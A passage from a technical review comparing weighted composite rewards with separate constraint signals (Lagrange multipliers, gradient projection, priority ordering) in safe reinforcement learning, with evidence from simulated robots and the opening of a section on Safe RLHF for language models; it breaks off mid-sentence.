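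PCGrad changes the direction of the summed gradient when the task and safety gradients differ in length. If the designer doubles the safety gradient to (−1.2, 1.6), PCGrad's total is (0.64, 2.08), which improves both signals. But this equals 2.2 times the original task gradient plus 2.6 times the original safety gradient, so the ratio of safety to task is about 1.2 instead of the 2 the designer asked for. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, prove that PCGrad always amounts to rescaling the gradients at each step. PCGrad also protects the task from the constraint as much as the constraint from the task, which is a drawback if the constraint is the one that matters.

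In Yu and colleagues' account, conflicting gradients do damage when one is also much longer than the other and the objective curves sharply. A step then gains less than expected on the dominant objective and loses more than expected on the other.

On Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, a single policy trained with PCGrad and the standard Soft Actor-Critic algorithm solved all ten tasks in the smaller set and about 70% of the 50 tasks in the larger one. Ordinary joint training solved fewer than half in each. Training a separate agent for each task worked as well as PCGrad but needed about 2 million more samples for the smaller set and 15 million more for the larger one.

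PCGrad can also stall. For two convex objectives, Yu and colleagues prove that it ends either at the optimum or at a point where the gradients are exactly opposed and both projections are zero. They expect random variation between batches to prevent the second outcome in practice. But if the delivery robot chooses only between Short and Long, it has a single probability to adjust, and raising that probability always adds both reward and collisions. The two gradients are therefore exactly opposed everywhere, and PCGrad never changes the robot's policy.

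With three or more gradients, a later projection can bring back a conflict that an earlier one removed. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) suggests that removing the conflicting part of a gradient isn't always right, because PCGrad works well only when the projections are done in random order. *Gradient Deconfliction via Orthogonal Projections onto Subspaces For Multi-task Learning* (2025) instead makes each conflicting gradient perpendicular to all the others at once, so the resulting sum can't conflict with any of the original gradients.

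### Whether a tuned weighted sum does as well

Two studies from 2022 found that these methods had no real advantage over a weighted sum. Kurin and colleagues tested PCGrad and several related methods on three image datasets and Meta-World, and none consistently beat simply adding up the losses.

On Meta-World, this contradicts Yu and colleagues' result. Kurin and colleagues had improved the baseline with ordinary techniques: a larger store of past experience, a penalty on large network parameters and better scaling of the rewards. They suspect that the earlier baseline did badly because it didn't normalise the rewards. On the 50-task set, PCGrad's average was slightly higher than the plain sum's, but not significantly. A run took more than a week with PCGrad and about 15 hours with the sum.

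In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) trained translation models on pairs of languages and varied the weights to trace the best available trade-offs. For English into French and Chinese, every gradient method they tried gave results on the same trade-off curve as the weighted sums. In most runs the effective weights hardly changed during training, so the methods behaved much like weighted sums with fixed weights.

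When Romanian, which had far less training data, replaced Chinese, weights of about 0.3 and 0.7 gave the best test results on both languages at once, and the gradient methods did worse. Computing separate gradients also slowed training from about 12 steps per second to about 5. Using that time to train a network four times as deep improved every trade-off.

Xin and colleagues also suggest that the earlier successes may come from how researchers choose learning rates. Researchers often try only three, each ten times the last. Shifting these values changed the results six to seven times as much as changing the random seed did, so a new method can seem better just because one of the values tried with it happened to be good. Kurin and colleagues suggest that gradient methods work partly by reducing overfitting, which techniques that need less computation also do. They accept that the plain sum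 may fall short in some settings.

*Recon* (2023) measured how often gradients conflicted during training and found that methods like PCGrad reduced conflicts only slightly, and sometimes increased them. It instead gives each task its own copy of the layers where conflicts are worst. Separate copies don't suit a safety constraint, because the constraint and the task reward apply to the same action.

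This difference also limits how far the multi-task results apply here. On one of Kurin and colleagues' image datasets, most methods, including the plain sum, drove the training loss of every task towards its minimum, so little trade-off between tasks remained. But the delivery robot can't earn Short's reward without Short's collisions, however large its network is. The studies support using a weighted sum to combine objectives during training, but they don't show that an engineer can pick the right weights beforehand, or that suitable weights exist for a given threshold.

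### Choosing among several constraint gradients

Constraints can conflict with each other as well as with the task. *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car that has to stay in its lane, avoid collisions and keep above a minimum speed. In one situation, staying in lane requires nearly the same change to the policy as avoiding collisions, but the opposite change to keeping up speed. Adding the three constraints' gradients counts the shared change twice and can leave the policy stuck between the opposing changes.

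Their method, GradS, takes the gradient of each cost, multiplied by its multiplier, and builds the safety part of each update as follows:

1. Shuffle the constraints and keep the first.
2. Keep each later constraint only if its gradient is neither too similar nor too opposed to any already kept.
3. Pick one of the kept gradients at random.
4. Multiply it by the share of constraints kept.

If the lane-keeping gradient comes first in the shuffle, GradS drops the other two and applies a third of the lane-keeping gradient. The update still includes the task gradient, and GradS doesn't check whether the task gradient conflicts with the safety part.

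Yao and colleagues tested this on simulated robots that earn reward for following a circle. One version of the task limits leaving the area and driving too fast, and a harder version also limits driving too slowly. Each cell below gives the reward and then the highest cost as a multiple of its threshold, so a cost above 1 is a violation. The figures are averages over four learning algorithms with five random seeds each.

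| Constraint gradients used | Drone, two limits | Drone, three limits | Car, three limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, added up | 230, 0.84 | 312, 1.75 | 22, 2.94 |
| Largest violation only | 242, 0.84 | 314, 1.70 | 5, 2.73 |
| One at random | 425, 2.21 | 633, 3.06 | 213, 1.44 |
| GradS | 367, 0.92 | 551, 1.01 | 197, 0.72 |

Adding all the gradients kept the drone within two limits but earned much less reward than GradS, and it failed once the minimum speed was added. Picking one gradient at random earned the most reward but broke a limit in every column. GradS had the best balance, although its average for the car obscures a result of 1.18 with one of the four algorithms. All four rows use multipliers, so the comparison supports GradS over other ways of handling separate costs but doesn't compare separate costs with a composite reward.

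GradS did badly in a harder test where a car had to reach a goal. With two limits, it earned a reward of 30.6 and exceeded one of them, reaching 1.11 times the threshold. With three limits, it stayed within all of them, at 0.98 times the threshold, but its reward fell to 2.2.

As printed, the rule doesn't check which costs are above their thresholds, so a satisfied constraint with a multiplier of zero can displace a violated one, and that update then contains no safety correction. The next shuffle may reverse this. Yao and colleagues' convergence bound gets looser with every gradient that GradS removes, which reflects the loss of information. They also acknowledge that comparing the gradients takes extra computation.

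### Switching to the violated constraint

Another way to avoid a compromise is to work on one signal at a time. CRPO, which Xu, Liang and Lan proposed in 2021, does this without any multipliers to tune. Before each update, it compares every measured cost with its threshold. If one is too high, the update reduces only that cost. Otherwise, the update improves performance on the task.

Suppose the delivery robot starts by always taking Short, with Long as the only alternative, and changes its probability of taking Short by 0.02 per update. It collides too often at first, so the first 25 updates reduce collisions and lower the probability to 0.50. The probability then alternates between 0.52 and 0.50, as one update increases reward and the next reduces collisions. The average collision cost in this phase is 0.051, just above the limit of 0.05. The policies in this phase are all close to the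 best feasible one, whereas multipliers made the robot swing between always taking Short and always taking Long.

How close the probability gets to the limit depends on the step size. With steps of 0.2, it would fall from 1 to 0.4 and then alternate between 0.4 and 0.6. The algorithm also ignores lost reward when it takes a safety step, so if there are several ways to reduce a cost, it may pick one that gives up a lot of reward.

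The "One at random" row in the table shows results for Yao and colleagues' adaptation of CRPO to multipliers. This version keeps the task gradient in every update and picks a constraint at random, whether or not the policy violates it, so its many violations are weak evidence against CRPO's original rule.

### Turning objectives into constraints

Kim, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use thresholds for everything. Their method, CoMOGA, takes the gradient $g_i$ of each objective, the gradient $b_k$ of each cost, the current costs and a preference weight $\omega_i$ for each objective. In its simplest form, it looks for the shortest change $\Delta$ in the parameters that satisfies

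$$g_i\cdot\Delta\ge\omega_i\,\epsilon\,\lVert g_i\rVert\ \text{ for every objective},\qquad J_{c_k}+b_k\cdot\Delta\le d_k\ \text{ for every cost}$$

Every objective must improve by at least a set amount, and every predicted cost must stay within its threshold. If the resulting update is longer than $\epsilon$, the algorithm shortens it to that length. If the current policy already exceeds a cost threshold, the algorithm drops the conditions on the objectives and only tries to bring the costs back within their thresholds, much as CRPO does.

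The two directions from the start of this section illustrate the rule. The cost gradient is $b=(0.6,-0.8)$, the opposite of the safety direction. The table uses a preference weight of 1 and $\epsilon=0.1$.

| Current cost | Step | Predicted change in reward | Predicted change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.06 below threshold | (0.100, 0) | +0.100 | Up to the spare allowance: +0.060 |
| 0.02 below | (0.089, 0.045) | +0.089 | +0.018 |
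| At threshold | (0.080, 0.060) | +0.080 | 0 |
| 0.02 above | (−0.012, 0.016) | −0.012 | −0.020 |

CoMOGA follows only the task when it is far from the limit. At the limit, it moves in the same direction as the projection (0.64, 0.48). Above the limit, it moves in a direction that reduces task performance. A fixed weight would give the same direction in all four rows.

Kim and colleagues tested CoMOGA on six simulated robot tasks with constraints, four in navigation and two in walking. The walking robots had to follow speed commands and save energy while meeting limits on balance, body height and step timing. The main measure was hypervolume, which is larger when a set of policies offers better and more varied trade-offs. CoMOGA had the highest hypervolume on all six tasks and met every constraint. On six further tasks without constraints, it came first in three.

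Kim and colleagues also replaced one part of the method at a time on the walking tasks. Combining the objectives in a weighted sum still met the constraints but lowered the hypervolume. Using multipliers for the constraints made the costs unstable. This is some evidence against the multi-task studies, at least for robots that fall over easily. However, nearly all the methods did well on an unconstrained walking task, which Kim and colleagues attribute to well-designed rewards.

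The separate gradients added little training time here. Training on one navigation task took 17.5 hours, compared with 16.7 to 24.1 hours for three rival methods. Solving for the step took about 0.14% of the time per update.

CoMOGA's weakness comes from not allowing any objective to get worse, because moving from one good trade-off to another usually requires making at least one objective worse. Kim and colleagues concede that their trained policies may cover only a narrow part of the range of good trade-offs.

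### Suppressing the task near danger

The rules so far apply one decision to the whole policy. Zhou, Booher and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications*, let the balance depend on the situation. Their method needs a critic for the task and one for each cost. If $Q_r$ is the predicted task return after an action and $Q_k$ the predicted future cost for constraint $k$, the update scores the action by

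$$e^{-\kappa\sum_kQ_k}\,Q_r-\sum_kw_kQ_k^2$$

where $\kappa$ sets how sharply danger suppresses the task. Suppose $\kappa=5$, there is one cost with a weight of 1, and two actions both promise a task return of 10. An action with a predicted cost of 0.02 scores 9.05, and one with a predicted cost of 0.5 scores only 0.57. A plain weighted sum with the same weight would give 9.98 and 9.50.

Objective suppression reduced collisions by 33% on a simulated four-legged robot with moving obstacles and cut violations at least in half in a driving simulator. Zhou and colleagues report no significant loss of task return in either case. Both results come from combining the method with Recovery RL, which trains a second policy to take over when the cost critic predicts danger. The team found that objective suppression works better in such combinations, so these results don't measure its effect alone.

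The formula has no threshold, only the fixed settings $\kappa$ and $w_k$. Zhou and colleagues show that it resembles a multiplier that varies by state, but this multiplier changes with the predicted danger rather than the constraint error. The formula can't hold collisions at 0.05, and it suppresses nothing if the cost critic fails to predict the danger.

The formula, at least as printed, can also favour dangerous actions when task returns are negative, because suppression shrinks losses as well as gains. If both actions in the example had a task return of −10 instead of 10, the safe one would score −9.05 and the dangerous one −1.07. The product reward had the same flaw.

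### Strict priority order

A designer may want the safest possible behaviour without knowing what level of safety is possible. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, by Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, ranks the signals instead of weighting them. One version of the method learns a value estimate for each signal. To choose an action, it keeps the actions whose estimated value on the top signal is within a tolerance $\tau$ of the best, then applies the same test to the remaining actions using the next signal.

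For the delivery robot, suppose that avoiding collisions comes first and the task reward second. With a tolerance of 0.01, only Long passes the collision test. With 0.05, Middle also passes and is chosen for its higher reward. With 0.10, the robot takes Short. The tolerance works like a threshold measured from the safest available option, so at least one option always passes. In longer tasks, however, the agent can use up the tolerance at every decision. The guaranteed limit on the total loss of safety is $\tau/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 times the tolerance when $\gamma=0.99$.

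A second version trains the policy directly, using multipliers to keep each higher-priority signal near the best level reached so far. Skalse and colleagues compared both versions with RCPO and two other constrained methods in three environments, with ten runs each. The results varied:

- On a cart that had to balance a pole without leaving a safe region, the version that learns action values earned the most reward of the safer agents.
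- On a large grid with unsafe squares and a 10% chance of a random move at each step, the same version was the safest of all but earned no reward. The versions that train the policy directly were about as safe as RCPO and earned much more.
- At a busy road junction, every method collided about as often as an agent acting at random, yet the agents still learned to reach their destination more often.

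The grid result shows that under strict priority, if standing still is slightly safer than moving, no amount of reward makes moving worthwhile. Skalse and colleagues describe the junction result as failing gracefully, since the agents at least improved on the second signal. That description is generous for a safety constraint, because the designer put collisions first and got a policy that reaches its destination more often but crashes as much as a random driver.

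### Thresholds that no policy can meet

Sometimes no policy can meet all the constraints. On all three delivery routes, and any mix of them, the disturbance cost equals 0.20 minus twice the collision cost. If the owner keeps the collision threshold at 0.05 but lowers the disturbance threshold from 0.15 to 0.08, no policy can meet both, because a disturbance cost of at most 0.08 requires a collision cost of at least 0.06.

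Multipliers react to this in a recognisable way. If the collision cost is $c$, the constraint errors are $c-0.05$ for collisions and $(0.20-2c)-0.08=0.12-2c$ for disturbance. Twice the collision error plus the disturbance error is

$$2(c-0.05)+(0.12-2c)=0.02$$

whatever the robot does. With a step size of 300, twice the collision multiplier plus the disturbance multiplier therefore rises by at least $300\times0.02=6$ at every update. It can rise faster when the floor at zero stops one of the multipliers from falling.

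In the long run, the robot takes Short in about 58% of rounds. Its average costs of 0.058 and 0.084 slightly exceed both limits, and the multipliers grow by about 2.4 and 1.2 per update. After 1,000 updates, the collision multiplier is around 2,400. An error of 0.01 in the critic's estimate of one route's collision cost then changes that route's score by 24 points, which is more than the entire task reward.

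The other designs respond differently to the same two thresholds.

| Design | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| Fixed weights of 20 | Always takes Short, as before |
| CRPO | Works on one cost or the other and never on the task |
| CoMOGA | Keeps its starting policy, because no step satisfies both conditions |
| Priority order, collisions first | Always takes Long, or another route if the tolerance allows it |

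Kim and colleagues set the step to zero when their equations have no solution, so an engineer would at least notice that training had stopped. With CRPO, the sign of a problem is that the algorithm never updates the policy to improve at the task.

A fixed composite reward gives no sign that the task and the constraints conflict. Lowering a threshold doesn't affect training, which finishes normally with a policy that looks like any other. A test would show that the policy exceeds a threshold, but the engineer would have no reason to question the thresholds instead of looking for better weights.

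A multiplier can rise for a long time even when the limits are compatible, because the policy learns slowly or because a biased scorer records violations that didn't happen, as in Han's refusal constraint. Yao and colleagues' analysis relies on a feasible policy to keep the multipliers bounded, so a rising multiplier could also mean that no such policy exists. To tell these cases apart, an engineer can train on the costs without the task reward and see whether any policy meets all the limits at once.

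## Evidence from simulated control and robots

Researchers comparing a composite reward with separate signals would ideally keep the task the same and change only how they include safety in training. Few robot experiments do this, and most compare one constrained method with another or with training that ignores safety. Roy and colleagues came closest by trying both designs in the same video game arena.

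### Searching for weights

In the arena, a game character must reach a goal tile while meeting the marker and lava requirements described earlier and keeping its energy above a minimum level 99% of the time. Roy and colleagues first tried a composite reward that gives 1 for reaching the goal and small amounts for getting closer, and subtracts a fixed weight at each step for every requirement the character is breaking. They tried seven values for each weight, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the task reward, and trained an agent for 3 million steps on every combination.

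| Requirements | Training runs | Runs that met them and did the task well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Many, with weights from 0.1 to 2 |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

All seven weights met the marker requirement, which hardly interferes with walking to the goal. Lava is often in the way, and only two pairs of weights worked once the character had to avoid it.

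Some weights may still work for the case in the last row, since the grid could have missed a narrow range and 3 million steps may be too few for three requirements. But an engineer who completed all 343 runs would still have no usable policy.

### Multipliers with a fixed total

Roy and colleagues then switched to multipliers, with a yes/no cost and a target rate for each requirement and a separate critic for each cost. They also normalised the multipliers so that these and the task's weight always add up to one:

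$$\lambda_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{a_0}+\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j}},\qquad \lambda_0=1-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lambda_k$$

Training adjusts each $z_k$ using the constraint error, and $\lambda_0$ is the weight on the task reward. If $a_0$ and every $z_k$ are zero, $\lambda_0$ is 1/2 with one constraint and 1/6 with five. If training then raises the lava constraint's $z$ to 5 in the five-constraint case, the lava multiplier rises to 0.97 and $\lambda_0$ falls below 0.01.

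In one experiment, an agent was trained for 7.5 million steps under an impossible rule, never to touch the ground, which was then replaced with a feasible one. The ordinary multiplier kept growing, the critic's error diverged and performance collapsed. Training stayed stable with normalised multipliers. Normalisation therefore limits the damage from an infeasible threshold, but it also hides the multiplier's growth, which would have alerted an engineer to the problem.

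With one constraint at a time, the agents learned the task and met the threshold, on average over five seeds. Roy and colleagues then imposed five constraints at once, adding a speed limit and a limit on jumping, and trained for 10 million steps. The agents met all five thresholds but failed the task entirely. They settled into a trivial behaviour that broke no constraints, and they could hardly try anything else without breaking one.

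The remedy was to make success a constraint too, by requiring the agent to reach its goal in 99% of episodes. The agents then met all five limits and completed the task. Training went faster when the multiplier for success, $\lambda_{\text{success}}$, also acted on the task reward, whose weight became

$$\tilde\lambda_0=\max(\lambda_0,\lambda_{\text{success}})$$

In the example above, if the success constraint also reaches $z=5$, lava and the task each get a weight of about 0.49. Roy and colleagues call the success constraint a bootstrap constraint. The method also worked with four constraints on a much larger map with hills and buildings, although training took up to 50 million steps and the required success rate was only 80%.

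These experiments support multipliers over a weight search, but the comparison is uneven. The multiplier agents with five constraints trained for more than three times as long as each agent in the search, and they succeeded only after the researchers added the success constraint. Multipliers still needed far fewer training steps in total, with 50 million across five seeds of 10 million each, compared with about a billion for the 343 runs in the search.

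### Robots with a speed limit

Many standard tests have only one constraint. Safety Gym, which OpenAI researchers released in 2019, measured task reward and cost separately, and Safety-Gymnasium later succeeded it. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, used simpler tasks to test a method called FOCOPS. It first calculates an ideal update without regard to what the neural network can represent:

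$$\pi^*(a|s)=\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)}{Z(s)}\exp\left(\frac{A_r(s,a)-\lambda A_c(s,a)}{\beta}\right)$$

$A_r$ and $A_c$ are the advantages for reward and cost, $\beta$ sets how cautious the update is, and $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The algorithm then trains the network to imitate $\pi^*$.

Suppose the delivery robot picks each route a third of the time, with a collision multiplier of 40, $\beta=1$ and no limit on disturbance. The combined advantages are +0.33 for Short, −0.67 for Middle and +0.33 for Long. The ideal update raises Short and Long to 42% each and cuts Middle to 16%. This moves the robot towards the best feasible mix of routes.

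In the main tests, six simulated robots earned reward for moving but had to stay below a speed limit, set at half the speed of an agent trained without constraints. The table gives the reward, then the cost as a share of the limit, averaged over ten seeds. CPO is Achiam and colleagues' algorithm.

| Robot | PPO with multiplier | TRPO with multiplier | CPO | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,291, 96% | 1,586, 105% | 1,406, 97% | 1,830, 100% |
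| HalfCheetah | 1,141, 100% | 1,622, 109% | 1,471, 99% | 1,612, 100% |
| Hopper | 1,434, 98% | 750, 106% | 1,167, 97% | 1,953, 99% |
| Humanoid | 471, 94% | 4,062, 95% | 3,953, 79% | 4,530, 93% |
| Swimmer | 30, 101% | 21, 117% | 20, 97% | 32, 103% |
| Walker | 2,074, 100% | 1,153, 99% | 1,040, 95% | 2,486, 99% |

FOCOPS earned the most reward on five robots. On HalfCheetah, TRPO with a multiplier earned slightly more but exceeded the cost limit by 9%. All four methods keep reward and cost separate, so the large differences in reward come from how they update the policy. Researchers who compared a composite reward with only one of these methods could easily mistake an effect of the update rule for an effect of separate signals.

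The tuning favoured FOCOPS somewhat, because Zhang, Vuong and Ross searched for the best maximum multiplier for each of the three methods that use one, but also tuned $\beta$, which only FOCOPS has. The ninefold gap to PPO on Humanoid also calls for caution, because in a separate test of a million samples on that robot, PPO with a multiplier reached 73% of the unconstrained reward and FOCOPS 87%.

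FOCOPS has remained competitive, as its HalfCheetah result against *CSPO* in 2026 showed.

### Legged robots with more than ten constraints

Controllers for walking robots are often trained with ten or more reward terms, covering speed, joint limits, smooth movement and gait. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) report in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* that tuning the coefficients of these terms often takes several months. They kept three reward terms and turned the rest into more than ten constraints, such as limits on joint angles or a required trotting pattern. An engineer can copy some of these limits from the file that describes the robot.

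Their algorithm uses a logarithmic barrier. In its basic form, it maximises

$$J_r(\pi)+\frac1t\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\left(d_k-J_{c_k}(\pi)\right)$$

where $t$ sets the strength of the barrier. The effective weight on each cost is $1/\big(t(d_k-J_{c_k})\big)$, which rises steeply near the limit. With a limit of 0.05, the weight is $100/t$ at a cost of 0.04 and $1000/t$ at 0.049. The logarithm has no value for a policy that exceeds its limit, so Kim and colleagues adjust the limits during training to suit the current policy. To save memory and computation, a single critic network estimates all the costs.

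Kim and colleagues trained controllers for six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot, changing only one reward coefficient, and tested them on difficult terrain in simulation and on real hardware. The results are good evidence that controllers can perform well under many constraints, and that limits in physical units carry over between robots better than weights do. They are weaker evidence that constraints produce safer robots than a well-tuned composite reward, because many of the constraints describe style of movement and the main claimed benefit is less engineering work. Kim and colleagues also report better safety and task performance than an earlier constrained controller that still relied on hand-set cost coefficients, but the two systems also differed in their rewards and training algorithms.

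### Robots that follow instructions

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used multipliers to train one to find and pick up objects in simulated homes. Training counts safety violations involving five kinds of hazard: tight corners, obstacles that have gone out of view, fragile objects near the target, precariously placed objects and dangerous equipment. Each violation counts as 1. If a violation develops over several steps, it is counted only at the last step, which makes it harder for the model to learn which earlier action was the mistake.

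The next table gives the success rate and then the cumulative cost. FLaRe is an earlier reinforcement learning method without safety constraints. The RS in FLaRe-RS probably stands for reward shaping, which here would mean adding a penalty to the reward.

| Method | Find an object | Pick up an object | Find and pick up |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLaRe | 82.2%, 12.4 | 91.2%, 7.1 | 60.5%, 43.4 |
| FLaRe-RS | 75.0%, 4.8 | 91.8%, 7.5 | 45.0%, 18.2 |
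| SafeVLA | 86.5%, 1.9 | 92.8%, 0.4 | 63.7%, 8.1 |

If FLaRe-RS uses a fixed penalty, the result matches the usual dilemma. The penalty cut the cost by about 60% on the two search tasks, but success fell by 7 and 15.5 percentage points. On the pick-up task it didn't reduce the cost at all. SafeVLA had lower costs and higher success than FLaRe-RS on all three tasks. A different penalty might have done better, so this is evidence only against the composite reward that was tested.

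SafeVLA reports an 83.58% reduction in cost compared with FLaRe. This matches the reduction in total cost over the three tasks, and more than half of that reduction comes from the last task, where the remaining cost of 8.1 is still high for a robot in someone's home.

*SafeDojo* compared SafeVLA's method with several others on SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks with obstacles. *VLSA* (2025) introduced that benchmark, along with AEGIS, a filter that corrects the actions of a finished model. SafeDojo's own method learns from video predictions of what each action would do. It uses one network to score success and another to predict contact, and combines the two with a multiplier. The comparison covered 16 simulated tasks and five tasks on real Franka robot arms, with ten real-robot trials per task for each method. All the methods started from the same fine-tuned model.

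| Method | How safety enters | Simulation: success, safe success | Real robots: success, safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Collision-free examples | 52.1%, 39.0% | 20%, 10% |
| PPO | No further safety training | 54.1%, 39.9% | 36%, 14% |
| WMPO | No further safety training | 60.6%, 44.9% | 52%, 18% |
| WoVR | No further safety training | 50.6%, 37.6% | 66%, 22% |
| AEGIS | Filter on actions | 32.4%, 28.5% | 18%, 16% |
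| SafeVLA | Multiplier | 54.3%, 45.0% | 40%, 36% |
| SafeDojo | Multiplier | 64.5%, 53.3% | 76%, 70% |

Safe success means completing the task without touching an obstacle. Dividing the safe success rate by the overall success rate gives the share of completed tasks that were safe. In simulation, this share was about 74% for the three methods that trained for reward alone, 83% for both multiplier methods and 88% for the filter. SafeDojo and SafeVLA were equally safe when they succeeded, so SafeDojo's lead in safe success comes from completing more tasks. The pattern was the same on real robots, where the share was 92% for SafeDojo and 90% for SafeVLA. On a second set of simulated tasks, with obstacles in new positions, SafeDojo's lead in safe success shrank to about 0.1 points.

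Some of the lead may come from unequal training. SafeDojo and WMPO trained a separate model for each task, while WoVR trained one for each group of four tasks. SafeDojo also chose the multiplier's starting value using one of the 16 test tasks.

*ShieldVLA* (2026) claims to get better results than SafeVLA by separating the two aims differently. A learned safety critic estimates where the robot can still stay safe. Training maximises reward inside that region and teaches the robot to recover near its edge. Across five benchmarks, the average safety cost was 57% lower than SafeVLA's and the success rate was 0.13 higher.

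### One direct test of a fixed weight

The SafeDojo team also kept their multiplier fixed in one experiment, on a single simulated task. Both versions started with a multiplier of 0.3.

| Training | Success | Safe success |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting multiplier | 60% | 48% |
| Fixed multiplier | 68% | 46% |
| No safety network | not given | 38% |

The policy trained with the fixed weight completed more tasks, but more of those completions involved a collision. The results come in steps of two percentage points, which suggests 50 test episodes. If so, the difference in safe success is a single episode. The test gives clearer evidence that the policy needs some safety signal, but it doesn't show that adjusting the multiplier helped.

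The multiplier's starting value mattered far more. Starting values of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 gave safe success rates of 38%, 58%, 48% and 26%, respectively. This is because each update adds $0.05\times(\text{cost}-0.2)$ to the multiplier, so it can fall by at most 0.01 at a time, and training lasted only 20 to 100 updates. After 20 updates, a multiplier that started at 0.6 is still at least 0.4, twice the best starting value. Over such a short run, the multiplier behaves much like a fixed weight, so the engineer has to tune its starting value.

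### Violations during training

A policy that is safe after training may have caused many accidents during training. SafeDojo trained its video model and contact predictor on 750 simulated trajectories with collisions for each group of four tasks, then trained the policy only in predicted video. A SafeVLA model for one of these groups went through 4,282 unsafe trajectories during training. For the real robots, SafeDojo added 50 collision-free demonstrations per task and no unsafe ones.

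Constraint violations during training matter little if all the training happens in a simulator. Kim and colleagues chose their algorithm on that assumption. Roy and colleagues' results even suggest that violations can help, because the success constraint led the agent to break the limits until it found a policy that both respected them and did the task. An engineer couldn't use that approach on a real robot without some other protection.

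### Five kinds of learned behaviour

There is strong evidence that agents violate constraints to gain reward, with both composite rewards and separate signals. On the real robots, two thirds of WoVR's successful trials involved contact with the obstacle, as one would expect from training on the task reward alone. Multipliers can fail in the same way if they have a maximum. Zhang, Vuong and Ross tried several maximums for FOCOPS on HalfCheetah, where the limit was 50% of the unconstrained cost. With a maximum of 2 the cost was 47%, but with a maximum of 1 it was 61% and the reward was slightly higher. A multiplier stuck at its maximum acts as a fixed weight, and here that weight was too small. In the driving tests, multipliers also had less effect when the code summed the signals before normalising them.

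Penalties and filters can both leave an agent standing still. Tessler and colleagues' HalfCheetah earned no reward under large fixed weights, and five multipliers had much the same effect on Roy and colleagues' game character. On a SafeLIBERO task that involved moving a mug and a pudding, the AEGIS filter avoided every collision but never completed the task. A penalty can cause this by discouraging exploration, while a filter may block the only movement the model knows.

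**Exceeding the safety required.** CPO used only 79% of its speed allowance on Humanoid and earned less reward than FOCOPS. ROSARL's learned penalty also reduced reward, though its aim was as few collisions as possible. A low predicted cost is weaker evidence that an agent is safer than required. SafeDojo's predicted cost was 0.101 against a limit of 0.2, yet collisions occurred in about 27% of episodes, averaged over the 16 simulated tasks. The SafeDojo paper acknowledges that predicted cost and the real collision rate are different quantities.

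Methods that keep costs separate from the reward often end with costs close to the limit. In two further tasks, Zhang, Vuong and Ross had robots follow a circle while staying inside a safe zone, and all four methods ended with average costs between 47.9 and 50.4 against a limit of 50. This is the best supported of the five findings, at least for a single constraint, because each method was run with ten seeds. Some of the trained robots probably exceeded the limit, since costs vary around an average almost equal to it.

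Whether a policy meets its limit can depend on which checkpoint (a copy saved during training) is used, as Stooke and colleagues' oscillating multipliers show. Even a policy chosen because it met the limit may exceed it when tested again. Zhang, Vuong and Ross picked the best FOCOPS run that met the limit on each of six speed-limited robots and tested it on ten new random seeds. The average cost then exceeded the limit on three of the robots, by 2% to 7%. The theory and Stooke and colleagues' results link the oscillation to multipliers, but none of these robot studies tracks a composite reward in the same way, so they don't show that fixed weights give steadier policies.

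## Evidence from language models

Harmful answers in a conversation can't be counted automatically the way a robot's collisions can in a simulator. Developers therefore usually ask people to compare answers, then train a second model to predict their judgements, and use the predicted scores as rewards or costs. In this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), task and safety can merge before any reward is computed, in the question that developers ask the people who judge the answers.

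### From comparisons to a reward

An annotator sees two answers to a prompt $x$ and prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$. The reward model $R$ gives each answer a number, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference into a probability:

$$\Pr(y_w\text{ preferred to }y_l)=\sigma\big(R(x,y_w)-R(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If $R$ scores the first answer 1 point higher than the second, annotators are expected to prefer the first 73% of the time, and if the difference is 2 points, 88% of the time. Training adjusts $R$ to make the annotators' actual choices as likely as possible. PPO or a similar algorithm then trains the language model to produce answers that $R$ scores highly, usually with a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's answers have drifted from the starting model's.

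This formula depends only on differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a score of zero has no particular meaning, and a developer can't sensibly set a threshold on the scores.

A single "better answer" label also hides how the annotator traded helpfulness against safety. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One answer complies in an organised way, and the other refuses and mentions the legal risks. The first is more helpful and the second is safer, so an annotator who can name only one better answer has to decide how much helpfulness to give up for safety. The reward model learns the average of many such decisions. It is in effect a composite reward with unstated weights, and a developer who later wants a different balance may need new labels.

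### Separate labels and a cost with a zero point

Safe RLHF applied Lagrange multipliers to language models. Crowdworkers first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, where "safe" meant no risk in any of 14 categories, such as privacy violations or self-harm. They then ranked the answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness.

Labels were somewhat more consistent when annotators judged helpfulness and safety separately. Annotators agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference. When researchers checked a tenth of the labels, they agreed with at least 90% of the separate labels but fewer than 80% of the overall ones. Training on the overall preference made the model much more helpful but improved its safety far less than Safe RLHF did.

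The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The cost model $C$ learns from both the harmlessness rankings and the safe/unsafe labels. If $y_w$ is now the more harmful of two answers, and $s$ is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one, the training loss is

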